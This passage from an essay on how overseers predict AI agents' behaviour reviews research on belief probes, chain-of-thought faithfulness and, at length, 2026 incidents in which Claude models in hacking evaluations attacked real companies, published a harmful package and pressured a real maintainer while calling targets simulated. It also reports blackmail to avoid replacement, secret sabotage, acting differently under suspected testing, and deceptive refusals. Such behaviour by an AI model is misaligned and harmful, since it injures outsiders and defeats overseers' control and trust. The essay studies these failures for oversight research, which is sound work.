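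Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's beliefs about the original patients may be off by up to 0.1, it could expect treatment 1 to do worse by as much as 0.55 instead of 0.4. If the AI might be pursuing something unrelated to the outcome the observer measures, the observer can't use its past behaviour to predict its next choice. The same is true if the AI learns that something about blood pressure will change but not what. An overseer would have similar trouble predicting an agent that has been told only that "some folders have moved".

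Bellot and colleagues find that the range narrows when the agent is grounded in several environments, particularly ones that already include part of the change. Two other things can also help. One is data from the new environment, if the agent receives it too, and the other is knowledge of the causal structure, such as which measured factor accounts for the link between blood pressure and recovery. For the disk agent, the equivalents would be records of what it did after earlier moves, an up-to-date folder listing that both it and the overseer can see, and a rule that only one engineer may move folders.

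These are worst-case limits, because they cover every model that fits the data, however strange. An overseer with sensible views about which models are likely could still estimate the probability of the next prescription. But, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's planners, the overseer couldn't get those views from the agent's behaviour alone.

### What the agent says

The quickest way to find out which folder an agent thinks holds the backup is to ask it. Smith and colleagues think questioning is often sufficient if rewording the question doesn't change the answer. Questioning becomes unreliable when the agent has a reason to lie, which is when the overseer most needs a reliable answer.

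An honest answer can also leave things out. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), language models read descriptions of patients and gave the probability of an illness in one conversation and a diagnosis in another. If the stated probability reflected everything the model had worked out about the patient, also learning the diagnosis would not help an observer predict whether the patient was ill. But the diagnosis did help in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, though usually only a little. It reduced the observer's prediction error by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for the weaker Llama 4 Scout.

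For strong models, then, a stated probability is a good but incomplete summary of what guides the decision. Yamin and colleagues warn that a sufficiently sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass their tests by making its actions match its reports.

A model's chain of thought can lag behind what the model has settled on, even though it may look more trustworthy than an answer to the overseer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) stopped two reasoning models at various points in their chains of thought and tried to predict their final answers in three ways: using a classifier that read the network's internal activity, making the model answer immediately, and having another language model read the text so far.

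On easier questions, which mostly required recall, the first two methods could often identify the final answer near the start, well before the text revealed it. On harder science questions the gap was much smaller, and DeepSeek-R1's text and internal activity became more informative at almost the same rate. If finding the backup is a simple lookup, an agent may therefore settle on folder A and still write several sentences that appear to weigh the options. An overseer who takes those sentences for real doubt will overestimate the chance that the agent will check the disk first. Changes of mind in the text were more informative, because they appeared almost entirely in responses where the internal readings also shifted sharply.

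### What the network's activity shows

The classifier in that experiment is a probe. As a language model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small classifier trained to detect a particular kind of information in them. A truth probe is trained on the activations for statements labelled true or false. In principle, an overseer could apply one to the agent's activations for "the backup is in folder A" and detect a belief that the agent was hiding.

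It is hard to know what a probe has learned to detect. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that early truth probes failed on changes as basic as adding "not" to a sentence. They may have learned a feature that merely correlated with truth in their training examples. A probe that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. In Boppana and colleagues' experiment, simple probes that read one point in the text did little better than chance, while probes that combined information from the whole passage worked well on the same models.

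Probes may still help to distinguish belief from play-acting, which is hard to do from logs and statements. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models speak as historical figures, such as Darwin, and applied truth probes to falsehoods those people would have believed. They scaled the readings so that 0 was typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. With instructions alone, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character every time, but the readings changed little. Fine-tuning it on 300 answers in character moved them by only 0.05. More intensive character training moved them by 0.12, and the model then stood by 62% of the falsehoods when challenged, compared with 14% after ordinary fine-tuning.

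Sturgeon and colleagues also tested models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model more broadly harmful. In Llama, this training moved the probe readings for falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. Yet the model stood by its falsehoods 56% of the time, about as often as the model with character training, so the probes and the behavioural tests were not measuring quite the same thing. The researchers acknowledge that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

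None of these experiments tested beliefs about temporary facts in an agent's surroundings, such as where a backup is today, though these are the beliefs an overseer usually needs to know. Probes also require access to the model's activations, so an overseer who uses another company's model over the internet may be unable to run them.

### Whether there are any beliefs to find

Some researchers think it is misguided to look for an AI system's beliefs at all. Ward and colleagues note that the computer scientist Murray Shanahan has warned against applying words like "believes" and "knows" to AI systems. Sceptics point out that a language model learns to continue text. It can assert that the Earth goes round the Sun and then, in the role of Aristotle, deny it, so perhaps neither statement expresses a view of its own. Experiments have also found models that choose differently when someone rewords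 a problem, give probabilities that break the rules of probability, and act against what they have said. Smith and colleagues, who do attribute beliefs to models, agree that those beliefs depend far more on context than the beliefs of people or animals do.

An overseer can reply that attributing a belief to a model is useful as long as it predicts the model's behaviour, whatever the belief really is. Smith and colleagues, following Dennett, attribute beliefs to models on the same basis. Experiments can therefore help settle the dispute. If a model has nothing like a belief about where the backup is, its answers to different questions about the backup should not be consistent with each other.

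Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a model's beliefs can be inferred from its answers to questions. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions, some about how likely something was and others about what to do. They used some of the answers to infer the model's apparent degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, and then tried to predict the remaining answers from that number.

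For the most capable models, this one number ranked the remaining answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where chance would be 50%. It still predicted well when Smolin and Wilder presented decisions in a form, or from an area, that they had not used to fit their method. Adding a second number, in case the models' behaviour depended on more than one belief, did not detectably improve the predictions. Asking the best models for a probability gave over 90% of the full method's predictive power.

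The sceptics' case is stronger for weaker models, whose answers were much harder to predict. Many of these models also needed to be more confident before acting when the question was worded to present the action as a bet, although the stakes were equivalent. An overseer who uses a small, cheap model as an agent has less reason to expect that a belief inferred from one answer will predict the agent's next action.

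The belief may also be specific to one run of the model. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Asking a fresh copy of an agent where the backup is will therefore give a poorer estimate of what the original believes than asking a copy that shares the original's reasoning up to that point.

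These experiments used single decisions about a question with two possible answers. A disk agent takes many steps and can gather information between them, and Smolin and Wilder leave such tasks to future work. An overseer could adapt their test by restarting copies of the agent from the point in the log just before the deletion. Each copy would get a different question, such as how likely the backup is to be in A, whether to bet on it, or whether to delete A without looking. If one probability fits most of the answers, the overseer has good reason to use it in the forward calculation.

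## Whether agents act on the beliefs they state: the Claude cybersecurity incidents of 2026

A belief that fits an agent's answers helps an overseer predict what the agent will do only if the agent acts on that belief. Some early evidence comes from *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It describes experiments in which an AI agent at a fictional company learns that an executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. The agent can threaten to expose the affair unless he drops the plan.

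In one version, the prompt instructed Claude Opus 4 to decide whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before going on. In 107 of 500 runs, it said the situation was real, and it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of those runs. In 324 runs, it said it was in an evaluation, and it blackmailed him in 6.5% of those. In the other 69 runs, it didn't commit to either answer.

The figures can't establish whether believing the threat is real causes Opus 4 to resort to blackmail, because the researchers did not choose what it concluded in each run. The same reasoning produced both the conclusion and the decision, so something else in that reasoning may have caused both. For example, when Opus 4 dwells on the coming replacement, it might be more likely both to treat the replacement as real and to resist it. The influence could also go the other way, if Opus 4 tends to call the scenario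 a test when it already leans towards a harmless reply. Anthropic adds that a model's stated reasoning may not match the process behind its action, so the figures leave its "true beliefs" uncertain.

The pattern doesn't always hold, either. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simulated AI laboratory, where it often sabotaged an experiment it had objected to. It did so secretly in 7 of the 12 runs in which it said it might be in an evaluation, and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't say so.

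To show that a belief causes an action, researchers have to change the belief, keep everything else the same and see whether the action changes. A series of accidents in 2026 led Anthropic to try this.

### What happened in the hacking exercises

Anthropic measures its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find hidden text, the flag. In the exercises that went wrong, the models' prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, believed this too, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the open internet.

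This is the case from the disk example in which the agent and the overseer share the same false belief. An overseer could have correctly predicted that the models would attack whatever they could reach, but not foreseen that they would attack real companies.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the first cases in July, after a review of 141,006 runs:

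- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry, hoping to reach the fictional company that way. Fifteen outside systems installed it before the registry removed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the flag in its fictional target. It came across a real company with almost the same name, attacked that instead, downloaded user data and deleted an account. Four separate runs mistook the same company for the target.
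- An unreleased research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It took neighbouring systems for other contestants' targets and broke into one, but stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut itself off from its target and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run. In the meantime, it broke into an outside system and read one person's private information. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

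### Two explanations of the same transcripts

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents to a false belief held by the models. The prompt had ruled out internet access, and hacking exercises often include realistic details, so the models could easily mistake a real website for part of the exercise. Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the model). It was also somewhat reassured that the research model decided to stop.

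Even by that account, Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then argued itself out of this concern, partly on the grounds that the systems showed a date in 2026, which it took as proof that they were staged.

In September, after further tests, Anthropic accepted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, a readiness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

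An overseer needs a different remedy for each explanation. Better information should stop a model that is honestly mistaken, but a model that distorts evidence to suit its task may distort the new information too.

Most of the evidence on this question comes from Anthropic's investigation of its own models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed in September to examine all four incidents, with access to Anthropic's staff and to other transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own experiments after a similar incident.

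### Changing what the models saw

Anthropic's investigators relied mainly on reading what the models did and the reasons they gave. To test what had caused the harmful actions, they also used resampling, in which they edited what a model had just read and reran the model many times from that point. They trust this method less because its results are sensitive to implementation details.

The investigators reran Mythos 5 from action 58, when it was exploring the systems within its reach, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. In unedited reruns from action 67, it said the target might be real about 11% of the time. Adding evidence that the target was real raised this to 88%, but the share of reruns in which it continued beyond the exercise stayed near 45%. From action 58, that share was between 74% and 89%, whatever evidence the investigators added.

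The investigators did change Mythos 5's behaviour with one edit, a line stating that the server was live on the public internet and was not a replica. With that line inserted, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

The research model gave a very different result. The investigators reran it from the moment it had recognised a real company and let it take up to ten more actions. It stood down in only 5.5% of reruns, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck. When the investigators replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, the model never stood down.

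They then wrote the opening of the model's reasoning themselves. The model stood down every time when the opening stated that the target was real, 14% of the time when the opening was neutral, and never when it stated that the internet was simulated.

Opus 4.7 had never claimed to be in a simulation. When asked at various points whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time. But it also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to be there, because it could reach the site from the exercise network and the name matched. The investigators therefore tested the two beliefs separately. A registration record showing that the business was years old made little difference. Opus 4.7 engaged the company's system in 67% of reruns with the record and 69% without it. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved reading rather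 than tampering. A message from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero.

These percentages are rough. In a separate single-turn test from action 67, Mythos 5 went ahead about 77% of the time rather than 45%. Anthropic used other AI models to grade the results and is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate.

### What each way of predicting would have forecast

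To compare the forecasts, suppose the agent wants the flag but doesn't want to attack outsiders. The research model at least claimed this about itself. When asked whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers. Suppose also that the overseer knows the targets are real and off limits, and infers the agent's beliefs from its statements.

| Test | Objective-reasons model | Belief-desire model | Knowledge-tracking model | Reruns in which the agent went ahead |
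| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5, no edit | Stops | Attacks | Unsure | About 45% |
| Mythos 5, more evidence of reality | Stops | Attacks less | Unsure | About 45% |
| Mythos 5, told the server is live | Stops | Stops | Stops | 0% by the original route |
| Research model, no edit | Stops | Attacks | Unsure | 94.5% |
| Research model, reasoning begins with "real" | Stops | Stops | Stops | 0% |
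| Research model, reasoning begins with "simulated" | Stops | Attacks | Unsure | 100% |
| Opus 4.7, no edit | Stops | Attacks | Unsure | 69% |
| Opus 4.7, record of a real business | Stops | Attacks | Unsure | 67% |
| Opus 4.7, notice on the site | Stops | Stops | Stops | 23% |
| Opus 4.7, operator's prohibition | Stops | Stops | Stops | 0% |

The objective-reasons model makes the same prediction in every row, because the edits change what the agent has read but not what is true. If an overseer instead assumed that the agent cares only about the flag, the model would predict an attack in every row. That would be closer to what happened in the incidents, but it still wouldn't explain why some edits stopped the agent.

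The belief-desire model predicted Opus 4.7's behavior best by a wide margin, but only if the overseer asked about the right belief. An overseer who asked only whether Opus 4.7 knew the company was real would have heard "yes" and expected it to stop. The knowledge-tracking model cannot represent Opus 4.7's belief that it had permission, because that belief was false. An overseer using that model could conclude only that Opus 4.7 didn't know its actions were forbidden.

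The belief-desire model also did best for the research model, but the test overstates how well it works. An overseer normally has to find out what an agent believes, whereas here the investigators had written the belief into the model's reasoning. Language models also tend to continue a text consistently with how it began, so a model whose reasoning begins with "this is a real company" may go on to write "I should stop" whether or not anything like a belief has changed. Similarly, the messages that stopped Opus 4.7 contained prohibitions as well as evidence, and it may simply have obeyed the prohibitions.

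Mythos 5 is the hard case. Its statements changed a great deal but its actions did not, so an overseer who relied on those statements would have expected a drop that did not occur. The knowledge-tracking model did somewhat better because it counts a suspicion as a lack of knowledge, and so predicts no change until somebody tells the agent outright. But it did not predict that Mythos 5 would go ahead far more often at action 58 than at action 67.

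### Whether the edits changed beliefs or only words

One explanation for Mythos 5's steady action rate is that it was indifferent to whether the target was real. Anthropic found five places in the original transcript where the model encountered evidence that the target was real and wrote that its next step would work either way, but it wasn't considering anything harmful in any of them. An indifferent agent would also have continued after learning that the server was live.

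Another possibility is that the edits changed what Mythos 5 wrote without much changing what it believed. The investigators let some reruns continue and then asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. After edits that gave evidence of reality, 17% of the answers acknowledged that they might, compared with 10% after no edit and 3% after edits that gave evidence of a simulation. The increase from 10% to 17% is small enough that it could be due to chance, whereas the same kind of edit had raised mentions of reality by 77 percentage points at action 67.

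The probabilistic version of the belief-desire model shows how both results could occur. Suppose capturing the flag is worth 1 to the agent, attacking a real outsider costs it *H*, and stopping is worth nothing. If *p* is the agent's probability that the target is real, it should go ahead when

*(1 − p) × 1 > p × H*, or equivalently *H < (1 − p) ÷ p*

An agent that thinks there is a 1% chance of harming a real outsider will go ahead unless it considers that harm at least 99 times as bad as the flag is good. If new evidence raises the probability to 5%, the threshold falls to 19 times. An agent that considers the harm 10 times as bad will attack in both cases, although in the second it might well say that the target could be real. It will stop only if the probability rises above about 9%, which would surely happen if it were told plainly that the server is live.

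On this reading, Mythos 5 acted on its beliefs all along, and the overseer mistook "it might be real" for a belief that it was real. Even if the model sincerely put the chance at 5%, it could still be called reckless, because few people would accept a 5% chance of attacking a stranger's systems to win an exercise.

In one exchange, the investigators asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead, it called its answer a lazy hedge and lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%, although it had received no new evidence. In 56% of the cases where the model had admitted some possibility of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it retreated to saying that there was no risk. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7% of them. An agent that cares about harm can justify going ahead either by finding evidence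 that the risk is low or by lowering its estimate without such evidence.

### Attacking after saying that it would do harm

AISI's incident took place in the same month as Anthropic's disclosure, but this time the internet connection was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried unsuccessfully to get harmful code into a stranger's software project, using fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it.

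According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model reasoned that the website hosting the project was probably genuine, but still treated the developers as part of the exercise. Asking an agent whether "the environment" is real may therefore not reveal what it believes about the people in it, much as asking Opus 4.7 whether the company was real did not reveal what it believed about permission.

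Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how much evidence it would take to stop the attack. They replaced the transcript up to just before the attack with a summary, and added up to 16 statements or clues that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the evaluation. They then either let Mythos 5 continue, with a simulator responding to its commands, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

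With about four edits, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that one plain statement was enough. The position of the statement may explain the difference. Anthropic inserted its line into the output the model had just received, while AISI's edits were in a long summary whose other contents still treated the maintainer as a target. Anthropic also found that a reminder of the task's limits lost much of its effect within three turns. The two experiments also involved different attacks, so position may not be the only reason.

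Other models shared Mythos 5's gap between words and actions. Of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared, six often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

An agent may be able to give the right answer when asked and still not use it while working, so these answers are not enough to conclude that the models attack people they believe to be real. One copy of the model answers the question while another continues the task, and the question itself directs the first copy's attention to harm. Without such a prompt, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

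The belief-desire model can't describe an agent that states a belief but fails to act on it, because the model assumes that an agent uses everything it believes. In the disk example, an agent might correctly tell its overseer that folder A holds live data, then delete the folder while following an old plan. The agent's answer would have falsely reassured the overseer.

### How the wish to finish can shape a belief

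None of this settles whether Mythos 5 reached its false belief through an honest reading of the evidence. To test whether the model could recognise a real system, Anthropic showed fresh copies of it each output from the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding text. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1% of actions, described it as simulated in 72%, and did not address whether it was real in the rest.

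The fresh copies lacked the rest of the transcript, which makes the comparison less damning. A model that has just read that it has no internet access has good reason to be suspicious of a realistic website, so it and a fresh copy can reasonably judge the same output differently.

That defence weakens as the evidence builds up. Suppose the prompt makes a model 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each output is just 5% more likely on the real internet than in a simulation. After 100 independent outputs, the odds would move from 99:1 against being on the real internet to about 4:3 in favour. The outputs in the incidents weren't really independent, since a simulation good enough to fake one website could probably fake the next, so the odds should have shifted less, but still in the same direction.

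Mythos 5, by contrast, became less likely to acknowledge possible real-world effects as it worked. The investigators paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to publishing the package, 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the package went out, around action 1,400, even though the model had been dealing with real companies' websites in the meantime. The rate jumped back to about 40% after the software replaced the transcript with a summary for the second time, which suggests that the model's own earlier text had been keeping the rate low.

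Two further results suggest that the model's answers depended on more than the evidence. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the investigators described the question as a private note that no operator would read, and in 13% otherwise. It also admitted possible harm slightly less often just after a dangerous action (13%) than just after a harmless one (17%), though this difference is too small to be strong evidence.

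The research model showed a milder form of the same bias. Fresh copies judged 66% of its evidence to be real, whereas the model had accepted 31% in its own reasoning. Unlike Mythos 5, it acknowledged bias when challenged. It conceded some bias in every answer, and in 28% of them it also revised its conclusion that the internet was fake. When the investigators reran the task and let it stop without penalty at the point where its target disappeared, it stopped every time, as one would expect if pressure to finish had kept it going. Yet in 210 of the 225 answers in which it said it wouldn't attack a target it knew to be real, it continued the task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

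Järviniemi and colleagues looked for bias in the models' arguments. Mythos 5, for example, had inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all pointing towards a simulation, and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested.

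That one-sidedness is consistent with a bias toward continuing. But the maintainer was real, so sound arguments that he was real were easy to find, and the models may not have needed bad ones. A fairer test would include a simulated target, to see whether the models ever made equally poor arguments that it was real.

A learned habit could also explain some of the bias. Anthropic says that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that it was in a simulation, which was true. Habit alone doesn't explain why the model became less willing to admit possible harm after it had committed to the attack, or why it was more open in private.

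Anthropic could not identify a single cause in training, but it found that rewarding a model for accepting that it can't finish a task helps. It had left a set of tasks that do this out of Mythos 5's final training, which it now regards as a mistake. A version trained on more tasks of this kind scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. This result supports the idea that the drive to finish distorts a model's judgement.

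The investigators also used a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words. Where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the descriptions for 19% of the relevant actions suggested that the environment was real, though the surrounding text expressed no such doubt. The descriptions can include fabrications, and Anthropic treats them only as weak evidence of a hidden doubt.

The evidence therefore points to a different explanation for each model. Opus 4.7 seems to have made an honest but careless mistake about permission. In reruns, it raised the question of ownership or authorisation only 1.5% of the time, but when investigators asked who had granted permission, it always conceded that its actions were not allowed. The research model's reading of the evidence was biased towards finishing the task, but it still acted on its conclusion. For Mythos 5, the best explanation combines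 a biased belief with a willingness to take risks that the belief didn't rule out. Its reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's AI monitors.

### Newer models in simulated replications

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. Another AI system simulated the environment and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because the AI simulating the environment was looking for failures.

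The models also differed on ordinary software tasks that they could not complete without crossing the boundary of their test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that in replays continuing the British transcript from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

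In every simulated run where Mythos 5 caused severe harm, it had said that something about the situation was fake. In 76% of these runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors.

The belief-desire model predicts this pattern, but an agent that invents an excuse before doing harm would produce it too, since each attack would still follow a statement that the target was fake. The targets in these runs were fake, so the results can't show what the models would do if they were wrong about that. The better evidence of improvement is that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and were less likely to do severe harm even when they reached that conclusion.

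The newest Claude model in Järviniemi and colleagues' comparison, Opus 5.5, produced no attacks. From reading its transcripts, they think part of this improvement may be because it recognised more often that somebody might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended. Models that suspect this generally don't attack, so this explanation would make the improvement less reassuring.

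An agent that thinks its situation isn't real can therefore act in opposite ways. It may attack the targets if it thinks they are props in a hacking exercise, or refrain if it thinks the exercise is testing its conduct. Opus 4 may have thought its conduct was being tested when it said it was in an evaluation and left the executive alone. To predict the agent, an overseer has to know what it thinks the test is for, as in the earlier example of the AI that lied because it had misunderstood what the human was checking.

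A model that behaves well because it suspects such a test may behave differently on a live system when it doesn't suspect one. AISI had to leave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of its experiments on the incident because the model recognised simulations too readily for the results to be trustworthy. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to count harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real, as Mythos 5 wrongly did.

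## When the agent knows more than its overseer

The Claude models in these incidents were wrong about where they were. An agent can also be right about something its overseer has missed, and this becomes more likely as agents read files that no person has time to open.

Suppose the agent and the overseer both know that the old backup is in folder B. Before deleting anything, the agent tests the newer backups and finds that they are all corrupt. Since the backup in B is the only intact copy, the agent refuses to delete it and leaves the disk full. The overseer, who thinks the newer backups are fine, expected the agent to delete it.

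The objective-reasons model makes this mistake because it uses the overseer's information. As far as the overseer knows, B holds a backup that nobody needs, so the agent has every reason to delete it.

To use the belief-desire model, the overseer has to specify what the agent believes, and can't specify "the newer backups are corrupt" without having thought of it. The Bayesian version can average over what the agent may have seen, but only over possibilities that somebody has listed. If the overseer gives corrupt backups a 2% chance, the model predicts a refusal about 2% of the time. If the overseer never considers them, the model predicts no refusals, and the overseer will probably suspect a fault or disobedience when the agent refuses.

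The agent knows everything the overseer knows, so the knowledge-tracking model doesn't give its usual warning that a prediction is unreliable, even though the prediction is wrong.

### Predicting the outcome but not the actions

The overseer could still have predicted that an intact backup would exist the next day. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, explains how such predictions work. A weak chess player trying to guess Garry Kasparov's next move can only pick the move that looks best to them, and would pick the same move for a lesser grandmaster. But they can still confidently predict that Kasparov will beat the grandmaster.

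In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict a single turn but expects to arrive. The disk agent is more like the driver than like Kasparov, because the driver knows facts that the visitor doesn't. Kasparov sees the same board as his opponent but is better at working out what follows from it.

The passenger's prediction depends on the friend wanting them to catch the flight, planning well enough to get there, and knowing the city. The passenger can believe that the friend knows the city without knowing any of the streets themselves. Similarly, an overseer can predict that the data will survive if the agent wants to protect it, is competent, and tests backups before deleting anything. The overseer is using the objective-reasons model without knowing the facts, predicting that the agent will do whatever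 those facts favour.

The essay *Vingean uncertainty* shows that this confidence doesn't come from adding up predictions of single moves. Suppose someone gives a probability for each move that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, might make, and an imaginary program called RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The person's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but they should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose, because only Deep Blue chooses moves in order to win.

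A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objects that there is nothing special about predicting a result without knowing the steps towards it. Anyone can predict that a thermostat set to 20°C will keep a room at about that temperature, without knowing when the heating will come on. The objection is fair, because a system doesn't have to be intelligent for this kind of prediction to work, as long as it steers reliably towards a result.

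However, predictions of this kind are coarse. Someone can know that Kasparov will win without knowing which pieces he will sacrifice, and an overseer who must approve commands one at a time gets little help from knowing that the data will be safe in the end. These predictions also apply only to outcomes that the agent's goal covers. An agent that cares only about customer data might delete the engineers' logs to free the space.

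### When the goal is in doubt

If Kasparov had taken a bribe to lose, his skill would have made his defeat nearly certain. The same is true of an agent that may have the wrong goal. Let *g* be the probability that the agent wants to preserve the data, and suppose that otherwise it wants to destroy it. Let *c* be the probability that it gets what it wants. The data then survives with probability

*g × c + (1 − g) × (1 − c)*

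If the overseer's confidence in the goal, *g*, is 0.9, raising the agent's competence, *c*, from 0.6 to 0.99 raises the chance of survival from 0.58 to 0.89. Even a perfectly competent agent can't raise it above *g*. If *g* is 0.5, competence makes no difference, and if *g* is lower, more competence reduces the chance of survival.

An overseer can predict some things about an agent without knowing its goal. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of an alien machine with superconducting cables, which an engineer could recognise as an efficient way to carry power without knowing what the power was for. Similarly, an overseer can expect an agent with almost any long task to try to keep its access to the disk, but can't predict from this whether the backup will survive.

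Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply an idea from economics to the same difficulty. A principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent, such as an employee, who has private information. They argue that this private information does no harm when the two want the same thing and the agent reports truthfully. If their goals diverge, the agent can choose what to disclose. A supervisor may be unable to see what the agent has read, how its network reaches a decision, or the reasoning behind its report, so it can take a lot of work to find out what the agent has left out.

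### What a surprising act reveals

The overseer knows that the agent has been examining the backups, so they can treat its refusal to delete B as evidence that it knows something about B that they don't. As with Suzy and the Italian newspaper, the overseer can infer this without knowing what the agent knows. They then have a reason to look at the backups before deleting B by hand.

How much the refusal reveals depends on how competent the agent is. According to *Vingean uncertainty*, a very unexpected move from Deep Blue mostly suggests that it has found a better move than the observer's best, while the same move from RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random, is probably a bad one.

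Suppose the overseer initially thinks there is a 2% chance that B holds the last intact copy, and that a well-meaning agent would refuse 95% of the time if B did hold it. The table shows the probability the overseer should give to B holding that copy after the agent refuses, under different assumptions about how often the agent would refuse if B didn't hold it.

| What the overseer assumes | Probability that B is the last intact copy |
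| --- | --- |
| Agent refuses needlessly 1% of the time | 66% |
| Agent refuses needlessly 10% of the time | 16% |
| Agent refuses needlessly 1% of the time, but there is a 5% chance that it wants to keep B regardless | 25% |

Even the 16% is eight times the starting figure and would justify testing the backups. But a fairly small doubt about the agent's goal removes most of what the overseer could have learned from a reliable agent.

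Kasparov seems to have read too much into a move Deep Blue made in 1997. Near the end of the first game of their match, the computer made a move that looked crazy, and it lost soon afterwards. Boyd recounts in *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?* that Kasparov spent the evening studying the move and decided it showed how deeply the machine was thinking. He never beat Deep Blue again, and its designers later revealed that a bug had caused the move.

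Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) gives a similar account, drawn from a book by one of Deep Blue's programmers. For one move, a bug made Deep Blue behave more like a random program, playing something other than the move it had calculated to be best. Outside analysts couldn't agree whether the move was weak or subtly strategic.

Kasparov had good evidence that Deep Blue was strong in general, and he was still wrong about that move. An overseer whose only evidence is the surprise is in a weaker position. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that an AI system could be unpredictable because it considers options that people find hard to think about, even if it is less competent than they are overall.

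A mistaken agent can mislead an overseer in the same way. An agent whose broken testing tool reports every backup as corrupt will sincerely refuse to delete B. A misaligned agent can mislead the overseer deliberately. If it has hidden its own files in B, it can refuse and let the overseer assume that it has a good reason. The more overseers trust unexplained refusals, the more useful this tactic becomes to such an agent. The overseer can reduce the risk by asking what the agent has found, since anyone can test a backup once they know which one to test.

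### Tong's oversight game

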